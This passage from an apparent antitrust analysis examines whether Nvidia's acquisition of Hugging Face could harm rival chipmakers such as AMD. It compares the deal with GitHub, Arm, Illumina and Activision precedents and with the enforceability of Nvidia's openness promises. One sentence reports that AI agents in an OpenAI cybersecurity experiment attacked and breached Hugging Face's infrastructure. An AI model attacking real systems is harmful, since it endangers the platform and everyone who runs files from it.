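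Delangue responded to these worries by saying that "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it". Forking a program means copying its code and developing the copy independently. Kerravala thinks the threat of a fork restrains Nvidia more than any promise could. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, added that open-weight models also run on vLLM and SGLang, two open programs for serving models to many users, and that these already support every available accelerator.

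Developers do have other options, although "every" may be an exaggeration. llm-d is an open system for running models across many machines, and its *Accelerators* documentation covers chips from AMD, Google, Intel, Nvidia and the start-up Rebellions. But these systems still partly depend on Hugging Face. vLLM, for example, uses parts of Transformers and normally fetches models from the Hub.

AMD could afford to maintain a fork of Transformers. A team of 50 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. As long as Hugging Face's version stayed open, AMD could copy the code for each new model on the day it appeared and add its own fixes. Customers who installed AMD's version would avoid most of the delay. The main difficulty would be getting them to install it, because tutorials and other software are written for the original.

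For a start-up like FuriosaAI or Rebellions, $20 million a year is a lot of money. The start-up would have to develop a chip and maintain a large software library at the same time. Guideline 5 calls this multi-level entry and treats it as a way a merger can keep new competitors out. So the possibility of a fork protects AMD much better than it protects companies just starting to sell chips.

A fork of Transformers would also copy only its code. It would not protect against misuse of Hugging Face's search rankings, private repositories, usage data or routing system, which are on the company's own servers.

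Another objection is that a chip seller benefits when models are cheap and plentiful. Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia wants more competition among model makers and cloud companies because lower model and cloud prices would leave customers more to spend on chips. ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* quotes the analyst Dai, who sees "strong incentives to keep Hugging Face open, vibrant, and multi-vendor".

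This is a convincing reason to expect Nvidia to keep the Hub free and full of models from many laboratories. It is a weaker reason to expect good support for AMD's chips. Nvidia would gain from a large supply of open models that run on any chip, but it would gain more if they all ran best on its own.

### Whether a monopolist can profit twice

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago developed a more general objection from the 1950s. They argued that a company can make only one monopoly profit from customers who use two products together, so a company that already has a monopoly in one gains nothing by taking over the other.

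Suppose the Lisbon insurer would pay up to $100 to run a model from the Hub. If the Hub is free and Nvidia is the only chipmaker, Nvidia can charge the full $100 for the chips. If Nvidia buys the Hub and charges $10 for using it, the insurer will pay only $90 for the chips, and Nvidia still gets $100. If Nvidia makes the Hub worse, so that the chips and the Hub together are worth only $95 to the insurer, Nvidia gets $95. A monopolist should therefore want the Hub to be as good as possible.

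The argument assumes that Nvidia has no competitors in chips. Suppose AMD also offers computing, which it would sell for $60 and which is worth $85 to the insurer because it is less convenient than Nvidia's. The insurer would come out $25 ahead with AMD, so Nvidia can charge no more than $75. If Transformers is late to support AMD's chips and this reduces the value of AMD's offer to $80, the insurer is only $20 ahead with AMD, and Nvidia can charge the same customer up to $80, which is $5 more, without improving its product.

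To deny that it dominates accelerators, Nvidia would point to strong competition from AMD and Google. But the stronger that competition is, the more Nvidia could gain by weakening it, and the less the Chicago argument helps Nvidia's case.

The argument can also fail over time. In the earlier example, a company that spends $100 million a year on Nvidia's chips would lose $0.9 million in the first year after switching to a rival. If better libraries cut the number of engineers needed for the move from 30 to 10, the company would save $8 million and come out $7.1 million ahead, so it would probably switch. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could prevent this by letting support for other chips decay. It would benefit by keeping a customer, which is easy to overlook in a test that counts extra sales.

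The Chicago argument also assumes that people use the two products in fixed proportions, but Hub users don't. A researcher may compare 50 models and run none of them, while a cloud company downloads one model and runs it on thousands of chips. Nvidia can't charge the researcher for the Hub's value through the price of chips, so it might try to profit from the Hub in other ways. Economic theory therefore doesn't rule out that Nvidia would foreclose rivals, though this doesn't prove that it would.

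### When users can leave easily

How easily users can leave the Hub affects both Nvidia's ability to use it against rivals and its incentive to do so. The table uses invented annual figures for a delay in supporting AMD's chips. Each cell shows the profit Nvidia gains on chips, followed by what it loses on the Hub.

| Delay | Users can leave easily | Users cannot leave easily |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $6 million gained, $1 million lost | $10 million gained, nothing lost |
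| One month | $45 million gained, $40 million lost | $120 million gained, $5 million lost |
| Six months | $60 million gained, $150 million lost | $700 million gained, $30 million lost |

If users can leave easily, a six-month delay drives them away, most of AMD's customers keep their chips and change their software, and Nvidia loses $90 million. A shorter delay earns Nvidia only $5 million, about six minutes of its revenue, and does AMD little harm, so Nvidia would be risking a lawsuit for almost nothing. If users can't leave easily, the harshest option is the most profitable.

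A company that only downloads public models from the Hub can leave quickly, while one with hundreds of private repositories can't. AMD's customers fall somewhere in between, depending on how many engineers they have. The threat of leaving also works only if users notice what Nvidia is doing. They would notice a six-month delay, but probably not a small change in routing or a look at their private files, so the threat does little to prevent either.

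Even profitable foreclosure may be too small to break the law. A shift of $200 million in chip sales would cover Hugging Face's entire revenue, but it would barely change competition in a market where Nvidia alone sells more than that in four hours. OpenAI's order for 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips doesn't depend on how quickly Hugging Face reviews AMD's fixes. To show a substantial effect, the department would need evidence of something larger, such as AMD losing most customers who lack their own engineers. The department could also argue that the purchase would discourage new chipmakers. Under Guideline 5, officials can count the fear of losing access as a harm in itself, and investors might hesitate to fund a chip that needs an Nvidia subsidiary's help to run the latest models.

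## What earlier merger cases show

Competition authorities and courts have reviewed several deals in which the buyer might have turned a neutral supplier or platform against its rivals. The closest match to this deal is Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the site where programmers share source code, for $7.5 billion in 2018. The European Commission approved it without conditions after a five-week review. In February 2022, Nvidia gave up its own attempt to buy the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued.

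### Microsoft and GitHub

When Microsoft bought GitHub, it sold programming tools and cloud computing, and its competitors in both businesses had customers who kept their code on GitHub. In its published decision, *Case M.8994* (2018), the European Commission examined whether Microsoft could make competitors' tools work less well with GitHub, make it harder to send finished programs to competing clouds, or keep GitHub's data from competitors. The same concerns would apply fairly well to Nvidia and Hugging Face, with chips in place of tools and clouds.

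According to a survey the companies supplied, GitHub had 40–50% of users across all kinds of code hosting, and 50–60% on a narrower definition. The Commission still concluded that Microsoft would have neither the ability nor the incentive to foreclose competitors.

Its reasoning on ability started with Git, the open-source program GitHub runs on. Git keeps a copy of a project's code and history on each developer's computer, so a developer can move the project to a competing site such as GitLab or Bitbucket. Many GitHub users already visited those sites. Most public projects had no contributors except their creator, who could move them without persuading anyone else. Cloud companies' software could also fetch code through Git, which GitHub did not control.

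Microsoft admitted that it could close the interfaces people use to export discussions and proposed changes from GitHub. But GitHub could not close them to just one competitor. Closing them would have stopped every outside tool that used them from working properly and made GitHub worse for everybody.

Microsoft argued that it had no incentive for foreclosure because it was buying the goodwill of younger open-source developers, many of whom distrusted it. Officials found no foreclosure plan in its internal documents. They did find that when Microsoft first considered buying GitHub, it had identified a risk that users would leave in large numbers. Every customer with an opinion told the Commission that its developers would switch sites, or at least refuse Microsoft's tools, if Microsoft favoured its own products.

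Customers risk nothing by giving such answers, and the published decision omits how many replied. Much of the reasoning still applies to Hugging Face. Its users can also use several platforms at once, and Nvidia also says it is buying a platform whose value depends on openness.

The point about closing an interface to everyone at once applies less well to this deal. It would apply if Nvidia slowed all downloads from the Hub. But Transformers has separate code and tests for AMD's chips, and Hugging Face could neglect them without affecting anything Nvidia's customers use.

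The buyers' market shares also differ greatly. The Commission put Microsoft's share of cloud computing at between 5% and 15%, depending on how the market was defined. Suppose that 90 customers leave a competitor that has 10% of a market and divide among the remaining suppliers in proportion to those suppliers' shares. A company with 10% of the market would gain 10 of them and one with 70% would gain 70, so foreclosing the competitor would bring the larger company seven times as many customers. Real customers don't divide so neatly, but any customers Microsoft drove away from Google's cloud would mostly have gone to Amazon.

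The Commission also spent little time on whether Microsoft might use private data against the companies that owned it, which is a prominent worry in Nvidia's case. It mainly asked whether Microsoft would deny data to competitors. It noted that GitHub's terms of service limited access to private repositories, and it thought the contents of those repositories were unlikely to matter for competition. But a repository showing that a customer plans to switch from Nvidia to AMD could matter a good deal to Nvidia's sales staff.

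Nvidia could ask the European Commission to review the purchase in place of national authorities, as Microsoft did when it bought GitHub in 2018. GitHub's revenue was too low for an automatic EU review, but four member states could have examined the deal under their own laws. A company can make this request if at least three member states have jurisdiction, and it is unclear whether three have it over the Hugging Face deal.

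### GitHub since the purchase

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised in 2018 that GitHub would "operate independently and remain an open platform" (Engadget, 2018). The Commission did not make his promise a condition of approval.

Developers still send code from GitHub to Amazon's and Google's clouds, so it has stayed open in the way that most concerned cloud companies. Its competitors GitLab and Bitbucket still exist. GitHub had 28 million users at the time of the review and more than 180 million by late 2025. No competition authority appears to have found that Microsoft used it to shut out a rival.

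GitHub remained independent within Microsoft for about seven years. In August 2025, its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he was leaving. Microsoft did not name a successor and moved GitHub into its CoreAI division, which did not violate any order.

The history of Atom, GitHub's free code editor, bears on Delangue's argument that unhappy users can fork Hugging Face's software. Microsoft had a competing editor, Visual Studio Code. The Commission reasoned that if Microsoft stopped supporting Atom, anyone could copy the code and continue it. GitHub retired Atom in December 2022, and volunteers continued it as Pulsar. Pulsar has remained a niche product, while Visual Studio Code is the most popular editor among programmers. Atom was already losing users, so its retirement may have changed little, but a right to fork evidently does not guarantee a serious competitor.

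The Commission's view of data proved less accurate. In 2018 Microsoft told officials that it had no concrete plans for the data in GitHub's discussions and proposed changes, and that it did not see what value the data could add. In June 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI assistant trained on public code, and records of how programmers fix faults have since become valuable for training coding models. The case shows how badly a buyer and a regulator can misjudge what a platform's data will be worth three years later. Copilot is not an example of foreclosure, because competitors could also collect the public code.

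In December 2025 GitHub announced a charge for automated jobs that customers run on their own machines, then postponed it within days after developers objected. That supports the argument that open-source users can restrain an owner. But those users could all see the change and it affected them directly, whereas a delay in support for AMD's chips would annoy far fewer people.

GitHub's record is therefore reassuring about a buyer with a modest market share and a reputation to repair, but it is weaker evidence about a buyer that already has most of the market in which shutting out rivals would be profitable.

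### Nvidia and Arm

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to companies that make chips, including Nvidia. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021 after a 4–0 vote.

Arm sold no chips of its own, and people in the industry called it the "Switzerland" of semiconductors. According to the FTC's announcement of the lawsuit, chipmakers routinely shared confidential plans with Arm because it was not a rival. The law firm Skadden (2021) pointed out that the FTC was worried about what Nvidia could do to other chipmakers through Arm, not about lost competition between Nvidia and Arm.

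The FTC alleged that the Arm deal would harm competition in three markets: driver-assistance systems, advanced networking chips for data centres, and Arm-based processors for cloud companies. It said Nvidia could withhold Arm's designs from competitors or supply them on worse terms, and would see those competitors' plans. It also said Arm might drop inventions that were good for its customers but bad for Nvidia. Each allegation has a counterpart at Hugging Face. In the last case, Hugging Face might not build a tool that made it easy to move a model off Nvidia's chips.

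Britain's CMA had already reached similar conclusions in July 2021. In *NVIDIA* (2021), a summary of its report, the CMA found that Arm had close to 100% of the market for processor designs used in those networking chips and that customers had only weak alternatives. It also found that Nvidia supplied over 90% of data-centre GPUs and that foreclosure would be consistent with Nvidia's "existing business practice to bundle certain products". This was a first-stage review, which required only a realistic prospect of harm. Even so, the CMA had concluded before the AI boom that Nvidia had market power in GPUs.

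Nvidia defended its proposed purchase of Arm with an argument that its supporters now make about open models. In NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), the companies told the FTC that Nvidia wanted more competition among processor designs, because cheaper processors would help it sell more GPUs. They presented Arm as a challenger to x86, the established design used by Intel and AMD. 方 reports that Nvidia is now presenting Hugging Face as an open rival to the closed systems of companies such as OpenAI. In both cases the argument is strongest on the product that Nvidia does not mainly sell, and less helpful for judging whether Nvidia would treat competing chipmakers fairly.

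Vanian (2021) reported in *Federal Trade Commission sues Nvidia to block its $40 billion Arm acquisition* that Nvidia had publicly promised to keep Arm's open licensing. By December 2021, Nvidia had expanded that promise into eight commitments. A separate company would license Arm's designs to everyone on equal terms. Firewalls would keep customers' secrets from Nvidia, and Nvidia would receive new designs at substantially the same time as its competitors. Other commitments covered technical support and the freedom to make products that work with any company's chips.

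The CMA had rejected an offer of this kind in July. It thought nobody could define the required conduct clearly enough, that Nvidia might find ways around the rules, and that breaches would be hard to detect and punish. The same problems could arise at Hugging Face. Suppose Nvidia promises that AMD's fixes to Transformers will be reviewed as quickly as Nvidia's own, measured by the median time. Hugging Face approves nine small AMD fixes in two days each but takes 40 days over the one that makes an important new model work. The median is still two days, so Nvidia has kept its promise, but AMD has missed most of the period when people were interested in the model.

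In November 2021 the British government ordered an in-depth investigation of Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm on competition and national security grounds, according to the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. Nvidia abandoned the purchase before that investigation or the FTC's trial finished. The FTC's head of competition called it the first abandonment of a litigated vertical merger in many years. No judge ruled on the allegations, so the case shows what concerns officials but is weaker evidence of what they can prove.

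Arm closely resembles Hugging Face in its neutrality and its access to competitors' plans. But chipmakers needed Arm's permission to use its designs, whereas AMD may copy Transformers without permission, so Nvidia is less able to shut out rivals through this deal. Nvidia's existing position is stronger than in the Arm deal, because it already leads in accelerators, whereas it was still trying to grow in the three markets that the FTC named in that case.

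### Mellanox and Run:ai

In April 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of the network-equipment maker Mellanox subject to conditions. Nvidia could not tie its accelerators to Mellanox's equipment, had to supply Chinese customers on fair terms, and had to keep both product lines working with other companies' products. It also had to honour Mellanox's commitments to open-source communication software. Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) attributes the conditions to fears that the merger would restrict competition in accelerators and networking.

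On 15 September 2025 Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not complied with the conditions on its 2020 deal (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). They did not say which condition it had broken. Nvidia may have failed to supply chips it had promised because US export controls prevented it. The announcement came during US-China trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025).

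An AI-generated timeline published by Caixin Global (2025) gives the maximum fine as 10% of the previous year's revenue. The timeline lists Nvidia's Chinese revenue for fiscal 2023 as $5.8 billion, so the maximum would be $580 million if regulators used that figure. In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. No final decision or fine appears to have followed.

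An unexplained finding made during a trade dispute is poor evidence that Nvidia breaks its promises. The conditions themselves are more useful because they show that a regulator could write down a ban on tying and a duty to keep products compatible, and that Nvidia was willing to accept both to complete a deal.

The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs between jobs, in December 2024, even though it thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. Run:ai had no significant market position, and its customers could use other software or write their own. Hugging Face is far better established than Run:ai was, so this decision helps Nvidia only if developers could replace the Hub and Transformers about as easily as Run:ai's software.

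Nvidia disputes the European Commission's power to review its purchase of Run:ai. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, but EU Reporter says Italy examined the purchase under a national power to call in small deals and then referred it to Brussels. The law firm Weil says Nvidia sued over the referral in January 2025, even though the deal had already received unconditional approval. Nvidia is asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the case, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex. It relies on a September 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court that the Commission may not accept referrals from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves.

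Italy did claim such a power, so the dispute is about whether a call-in power is enough. *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court* reports that the Commission worries about "killer acquisitions", in which large companies buy start-ups to shut them down, while companies complain of regulatory overreach. No judgment seems to have been reported. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal by the same route.

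### What American courts require

The Justice Department's best-known recent vertical case concerned AT&T's 2016 agreement to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, TNT and HBO. AT&T owned the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, whose competitors needed those channels. The department argued that AT&T would bargain harder over the channels, because if talks failed and a cable company lost them, some of its customers would move to DirecTV. It did not predict that AT&T would simply withhold the channels. The department's economist calculated that the merger would raise the average customer's bill by less than 50 cents a month.

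Judge Richard Leon rejected the case in June 2018, and an appeals court in Washington upheld his decision in February 2019. When two competitors merge, a court can presume harm if their combined market share is high enough. The appeals court confirmed that this presumption doesn't apply to vertical mergers, so the department must show from the facts of the industry that the particular merger is likely to reduce competition substantially. Nvidia's 90% share of high-end GPUs would help the department show this, but it would still need evidence about Hugging Face.

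Leon distrusted the economist's estimates of how many customers would switch providers. He gave more weight to evidence that earlier mergers of this kind in television had not raised prices. In Nvidia's case, the equivalent evidence would be how GitHub and SchedMD's Slurm software have fared under their new owners.

The government did better against Illumina, the dominant maker of DNA-sequencing machines. Illumina agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Other companies were developing similar tests and needed Illumina's machines to run them. The FTC ordered Illumina to sell Grail, and in December 2023 an appeals court in New Orleans found enough evidence that the merger was likely to harm competition.

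Illumina could have mistreated test makers before the merger, but it had little reason to while it profited from selling to all of them. Owning Grail changed its incentive, because cancer tests might eventually earn far more than the machines. Similarly, Hugging Face can already delay support for AMD's chips but has little reason to, because it doesn't sell chips, and Nvidia's ownership could change that. The court was also willing to protect competition among tests still in development, which could help the department argue that the purchase would discourage new chipmakers. But AMD has several alternatives to Hugging Face's software, whereas test makers had almost no alternative to Illumina's machines.

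The FTC tried to block Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard, but it failed to convince the court that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, would have an incentive to withhold the game *Call of Duty* from Sony's PlayStation. In July 2023, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to halt the deal. She found that Microsoft would lose a lot of money and goodwill by withdrawing the game, that no internal document described such a plan, and that the FTC's economist had not justified his assumption about how many players would switch consoles. An appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision in May 2025, and the FTC dropped the case.

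The department would face a similar problem in estimating how many AMD customers would switch to Nvidia if Transformers supported AMD's chips poorly. If it assumed that 5% would switch, it would need evidence, perhaps from a past delay in support. Foreclosure would be easier to argue in one respect, because a tiny increase in chip sales could earn Nvidia as much as Hugging Face's entire revenue, whereas *Call of Duty* on PlayStation was a large business.

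A trial judge in Texas also ruled against the FTC in January 2025, after it had tried to stop the mattress maker Tempur Sealy from buying Mattress Firm, the largest American mattress retailer. The FTC feared that competing brands would lose their places in Mattress Firm's shops. The judge rejected the FTC's definition of the market and was not persuaded that the deal would shut competitors out.

Which of these rulings a trial judge must follow depends on where the case is filed. A judge in Washington, D.C., would have to follow the AT&T decision, and one in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, would have to follow the Microsoft decision. The Illumina ruling binds only judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, though others may find it persuasive.

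### How courts treated promises of access

In all three main American cases, one of the merging companies offered rivals something more definite than a public assurance. About a week after the department sued AT&T, Time Warner's Turner division offered roughly 1,000 television distributors a contract term that let them, for seven years, take fee disputes to an arbitrator and keep the channels in the meantime. The department's economic model rested on the assumption that AT&T could threaten a blackout. The appeals court thought the offer had largely removed that threat and, with it, the model's relevance.

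Illumina offered test makers a 12-year contract with guaranteed access and the same prices as Grail. The FTC required Illumina to prove that the contract would fully preserve the earlier level of competition. The appeals court ruled that this standard was too strict and that Illumina only had to show that the contract reduced the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to substantially lessen competition. The court sent the case back to the FTC, but Illumina decided to give up Grail before the question was settled.

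Before buying Activision Blizzard, Microsoft signed ten-year agreements with Nintendo and several cloud-gaming companies and offered one to Sony. Judge Corley counted these agreements in Microsoft's favour. Nvidia, which runs a cloud-gaming service, had raised concerns about the purchase but supported it after signing an agreement in February 2023, so it knows from experience what kind of promise satisfies a worried competitor.

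Competition authorities have been harder to convince than courts. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2023), the European Commission's main concern about Microsoft's purchase of Activision was that Microsoft could withhold games from competing cloud services. The Commission approved the deal only after Microsoft made its ten-year licences binding. The UK's CMA blocked the original deal and accepted a revised one in which Microsoft sold many of the cloud rights to another publisher, Ubisoft.

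Huang's promises about Hugging Face are closer to Nadella's statement about GitHub than to any of these contracts. Huang named no competitor, set no time period and provided for no arbitrator. Nvidia could still offer a firmer commitment, even after a lawsuit began, as Turner did. The terms would be difficult to write, because an arbitrator can set a fair fee for a television channel by looking at what others pay, but would find it much harder to decide whether six engineers are enough to support AMD's chips.

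### The cases compared

| Case | What rivals needed | What the merging companies promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub | A neutral site for code | Openness, in a public statement | EU approval without conditions |
| Nvidia and Arm | Processor designs | Separate licensing company, firewalls, equal terms | Abandoned after the FTC sued |
| Nvidia and Mellanox | Compatible network equipment | No tying, fair supply and compatibility, as binding conditions in China | Completed; preliminary finding of a breach in 2025 |
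| Nvidia and Run:ai | Software for sharing GPUs | Nothing binding | EU approval without conditions |
| AT&T and Time Warner | Television channels | Seven years of arbitration | Department lost |
| Illumina and Grail | DNA-sequencing machines | 12-year supply contract | Harm found likely; Illumina gave up Grail |
| Microsoft and Activision | Popular games | Ten-year licences | FTC lost |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Software support and a place to publish | Openness, in a public statement | Undecided in early December 2026 |

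None of the earlier deals combined a buyer as strong as Nvidia with a platform as open as Hugging Face. Microsoft bought an open platform but had a small share of cloud computing. Illumina was dominant, but it sold proprietary machines that competitors could not copy. Neither case settles whether the freedom to fork Transformers outweighs Nvidia's incentive to neglect its competitors, which a judge would have to decide.

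Nvidia's rivals also help to make the product they depend on. AMD's engineers write code for Transformers, and Hugging Face reviews it. Television companies, by contrast, paid for channels under contracts that specified what they would get. Without a comparable price or contract for code review, the department would have to establish how much help AMD could normally expect before arguing that the merger would reduce that help.

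Several of those rivals are also sellers, if they still hold the shares they bought in 2023. Their stakes are not public, but even 1% would be worth about $119 million. A chipmaker that testified against the deal would be arguing against its own payout, which might make it a more credible witness. If the chipmakers say nothing, officials can't safely assume they have no concerns.

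## The companies' case for the deal and whether their promises can be enforced

A merger that gives a company the means and motive to hurt its rivals can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, or if something reliable prevents the harm. The fourth premise is that this deal meets neither condition. Nvidia and Hugging Face disagree, because they expect the deal to improve the Hub for everyone and have promised to keep it open.

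### What Nvidia could add

In a post on X quoted by The Robot Report, Delangue wrote that open-source AI had become an alternative to closed services, but that at a larger scale "it needs more compute, more support, more collaboration and more visibility". He said this was why Hugging Face went to talk to Huang, which supports Huang's account that Hugging Face made the approach. Huang wrote that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineers could help improve the platform's reliability, safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment.

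The best argument for the deal begins with Hugging Face's need for money. Delangue wants the company to grow from 18 million users to 100 million, and most of them will pay nothing. If each user cost Hugging Face $3 a year in storage and bandwidth (an invented figure), the annual bill would rise from $54 million to $300 million, twice the company's reported revenue. An independent Hugging Face would have to charge more people, tighten the limits on free downloads or keep asking investors for cash, whereas Nvidia earns $300 million in profit about every ten hours.

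Security is a second reason to want a rich owner. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity experiment attacked Hugging Face and, CIO Dive reports, breached its infrastructure. Companies run files from the site on their own machines, so one tampered file could do damage far beyond the site. Testing each of 3 million models for one hour on a GPU would cost $9 million at an assumed $3 an hour, a large sum for Hugging Face that Nvidia could easily afford.

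The companies also present the Hub as a counterweight to closed AI companies. Suppose the Lisbon insurer pays $100,000 a year for a closed model, and a good open one would cost it $60,000 to run. The closed model's owner may have to cut its price to keep the insurer, which would then save money without downloading an open model. The investment research firm Morningstar expects companies to use open models for heavy, monotonous work and closed ones for their most important tasks. If so, the pressure on prices would be strongest for routine work such as reading claims.

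### How a court would test the benefits

Under the 2023 guidelines, companies that defend a merger by citing its benefits must show that they could not get those benefits without it, and must verify them with evidence that doesn't depend on their own predictions. The benefits must also prevent a loss of competition in the market where the harm would occur, which usually means that customers there get them soon. They can't come from worse terms for suppliers or customers. American courts have almost never let benefits alone save a merger that they otherwise found harmful.

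Huang's claims are too vague to verify. He wrote that Nvidia "can help improve" the platform, without giving an amount of computing power, a date or a target. Officials would be able to check a more specific claim, for example that Nvidia had budgeted $500 million over three years to cut the Hub's outages from 20 hours a year to five. If such a plan exists, it is probably in the papers Nvidia's board saw before approving the price.

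Getting the benefits to users is less of a problem. The Hub is free, so everyone who downloads from it, including AMD's customers, would gain immediately if it became more reliable.

A 1963 Supreme Court ruling weakens the counterweight argument, because the Court refused to let a merger's benefits in one market excuse harm in another. Cheaper AI models would help the insurer, but the main harm under discussion is weaker competition in accelerators. Analysts told The Daily Upside that cheap open models could take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic that those companies might otherwise spend on developing chips to replace Nvidia's. In that case, making models cheaper would also weaken two possible rivals to Nvidia in chips.

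When two companies each add a profit margin to the same product, merging gives them more reason to cut its price. Vertical mergers often have this benefit, though Nvidia and Hugging Face haven't stressed it. Suppose Nvidia makes $2 on each hour of computing that Hugging Face sells, and Hugging Face makes $1. A 50-cent price cut would take half of Hugging Face's margin, but only a sixth of the merged company's $3. The merger could therefore make Hugging Face's paid hosting cheaper, but this benefit wouldn't extend to the Hub's free services, which have no margin to cut.

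### What Hugging Face could have done without a sale

Hugging Face had other ways to raise money. It reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia in 2025, which would have covered all the costs of serving 100 million users for 20 months at a hypothetical $3 per user per year. Salesforce's reported interest suggests that Hugging Face could also have found a rich owner that does not sell accelerators.

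Much of the technical help doesn't require ownership either. In July, working as separate companies, Nvidia and Hugging Face added Nvidia's robotics model Isaac GR00T 1.7 and its Isaac Teleop software to LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics library, according to The Robot Report. In late September, Nvidia and Anthropic released a security tool that they said could stop attacks like the one on Hugging Face, according to a headline listed beside 鲍's article. Hugging Face could presumably use such a tool without being an Nvidia subsidiary.

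Delangue described the benefit modestly, telling reporters that with Nvidia's support, "we have more chances to get there faster" (Fortune, 2026). Under the department's 2010 guidelines, which have since been replaced, officials counted only the time saved if a merger merely brought a benefit forward.

The companies can reasonably argue that investors who put in $500 million would eventually want a return and a partner can cancel a contract, whereas an owner that profits from chip sales might pay for a free Hub indefinitely. But Nvidia would profit from those chip sales whether or not it owned the Hub, so it could also commit to a ten-year contract. To satisfy the guidelines, the companies would have to explain why such a contract would not work.

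### The openness promises one by one

Nvidia announced its promises on 3 September in Huang's blog post and the 8-K filed with the SEC. The 8-K column below relies on descriptions of the filing in the secwatch.observer summary, the Inside the Suits tracker and a blog post by the software company Artificial Studio (2026).

| Promise | Huang's blog post | The 8-K |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all model makers | Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder" | Model makers and users may keep uploading and downloading what they choose |
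| Several clouds | Developers choose their clouds and inference providers | Apparently not mentioned |
| Rival chips | Support for several makers' accelerators will continue | Support for "other silicon vendors" will continue |
| No duty to use Nvidia computing | Stated outright | Apparently not mentioned |

Inside the Suits concluded that the last promise was missing from the 8-K and that Huang had made it only on his own X account. The promise does appear to be missing from the 8-K, since neither of the other two descriptions includes it. But the tracker was wrong that Huang made it only on X, because his post on Nvidia's official blog contains the same sentence. The tracker also overlooked the clouds, which none of the three descriptions mentions.

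Artificial Studio argues that the 8-K "goes further" than the blog post because a securities filing is a more serious document. In the filing, Nvidia also wrote that it would keep the platform open "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", a phrase missing from the blog post. This gives outsiders a baseline, since they can record how Hugging Face treats AMD's chips today and compare that with how it treats them in later years. But the phrase would not protect future chips, because Hugging Face has no existing practices for them. If Hugging Face already favours Nvidia because most of its users do, as Hartford believes, the phrase would protect that favouritism too.

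### Keeping every promise and still hurting a rival

Nvidia could keep all four promises and AMD could still lose customers. Suppose that in 2029 a company that uses AMD's chips wants to run a popular new model. It can download the files from the Hub, and nobody has to use Nvidia computing. Transformers supports AMD's chips, but the necessary fix arrived three weeks after the model. The model's page has a button for renting an AMD machine, but it takes two more clicks to reach than the one for Nvidia's, and the search results favour models tuned for Nvidia's chips.

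The promises cover access and choice, but not the order of search results, the routing of requests, the number of engineers working on other chips, or what Nvidia's staff may see. EconoTimes describes a stronger commitment, that Hugging Face would be "compute-agnostic" and would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware. That would rule out much of what happens in the 2029 example, but the article doesn't quote anyone making the promise, and neither Huang's post nor the descriptions of the 8-K contain it.

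Nvidia also set no end date for its promises, so there is no fixed period during which it must keep them. Inside the Suits plans to check the promises at closing and again a year later, a schedule it chose itself.

Huang's resignation in November raised the question of how far the promises depended on him. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said he expected Nvidia's "customer commitments" to continue without interruption, but according to the tracker, neither the press release nor the accompanying 8-K mentioned Hugging Face. Huang returned eleven days later, so nobody learned what a different chief executive would have done about the promises.

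### Who could enforce the promises

AMD probably couldn't enforce Nvidia's promises about the Hub. It has no contract with Nvidia about the Hub, and merger agreements usually prevent outsiders from suing over their terms. If Nvidia made its commitment to Hugging Face in the merger agreement, it will own the company it made the commitment to after closing. The former owners will have little reason to sue because they will already have their cash.

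The agreement may never become public. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia filed the 8-K under "Other Events", a heading for news that a company chooses to report. If it had reported the purchase as a major contract, it would normally have had to publish the agreement.

Nvidia's shareholders could sue Nvidia for lying in the 8-K, but they would have to prove that it never meant to keep its promise and that the promise mattered to investors. The second would be hard to prove because Morningstar considers the whole deal immaterial to Nvidia's future results. Even a successful suit would compensate shareholders but would not move AMD's fixes out of the queue.

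The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. It would have an easy case if Hugging Face suddenly refused to host AMD models, but a much harder one if Hugging Face were slow to fix problems, because the platform would arguably still be open. Rivals would need a contract with Nvidia or a court order to have a promise they could rely on.

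### The promise to host everyone's models

Nvidia warned investors in a new risk factor in its 8-K that government restrictions on AI models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox Business. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is not a forecast. But such restrictions would limit the promise to host models "from every model builder", since Nvidia can't host models that the law forbids.

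Fortune reported in August that Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot AI had released open models that rivalled leading American ones at much lower cost, adding to fears in Washington about national security and the AI race. The open letter that Huang and Delangue signed with more than twenty other companies urged the government to support open models instead of restricting them.

A ban would be hard to limit in scope. If a Portuguese developer adapts Alibaba's Qwen model to medical records and publishes the result, that model is only partly Chinese. Somebody would have to decide which of the many thousands of models derived from Qwen the ban covered.

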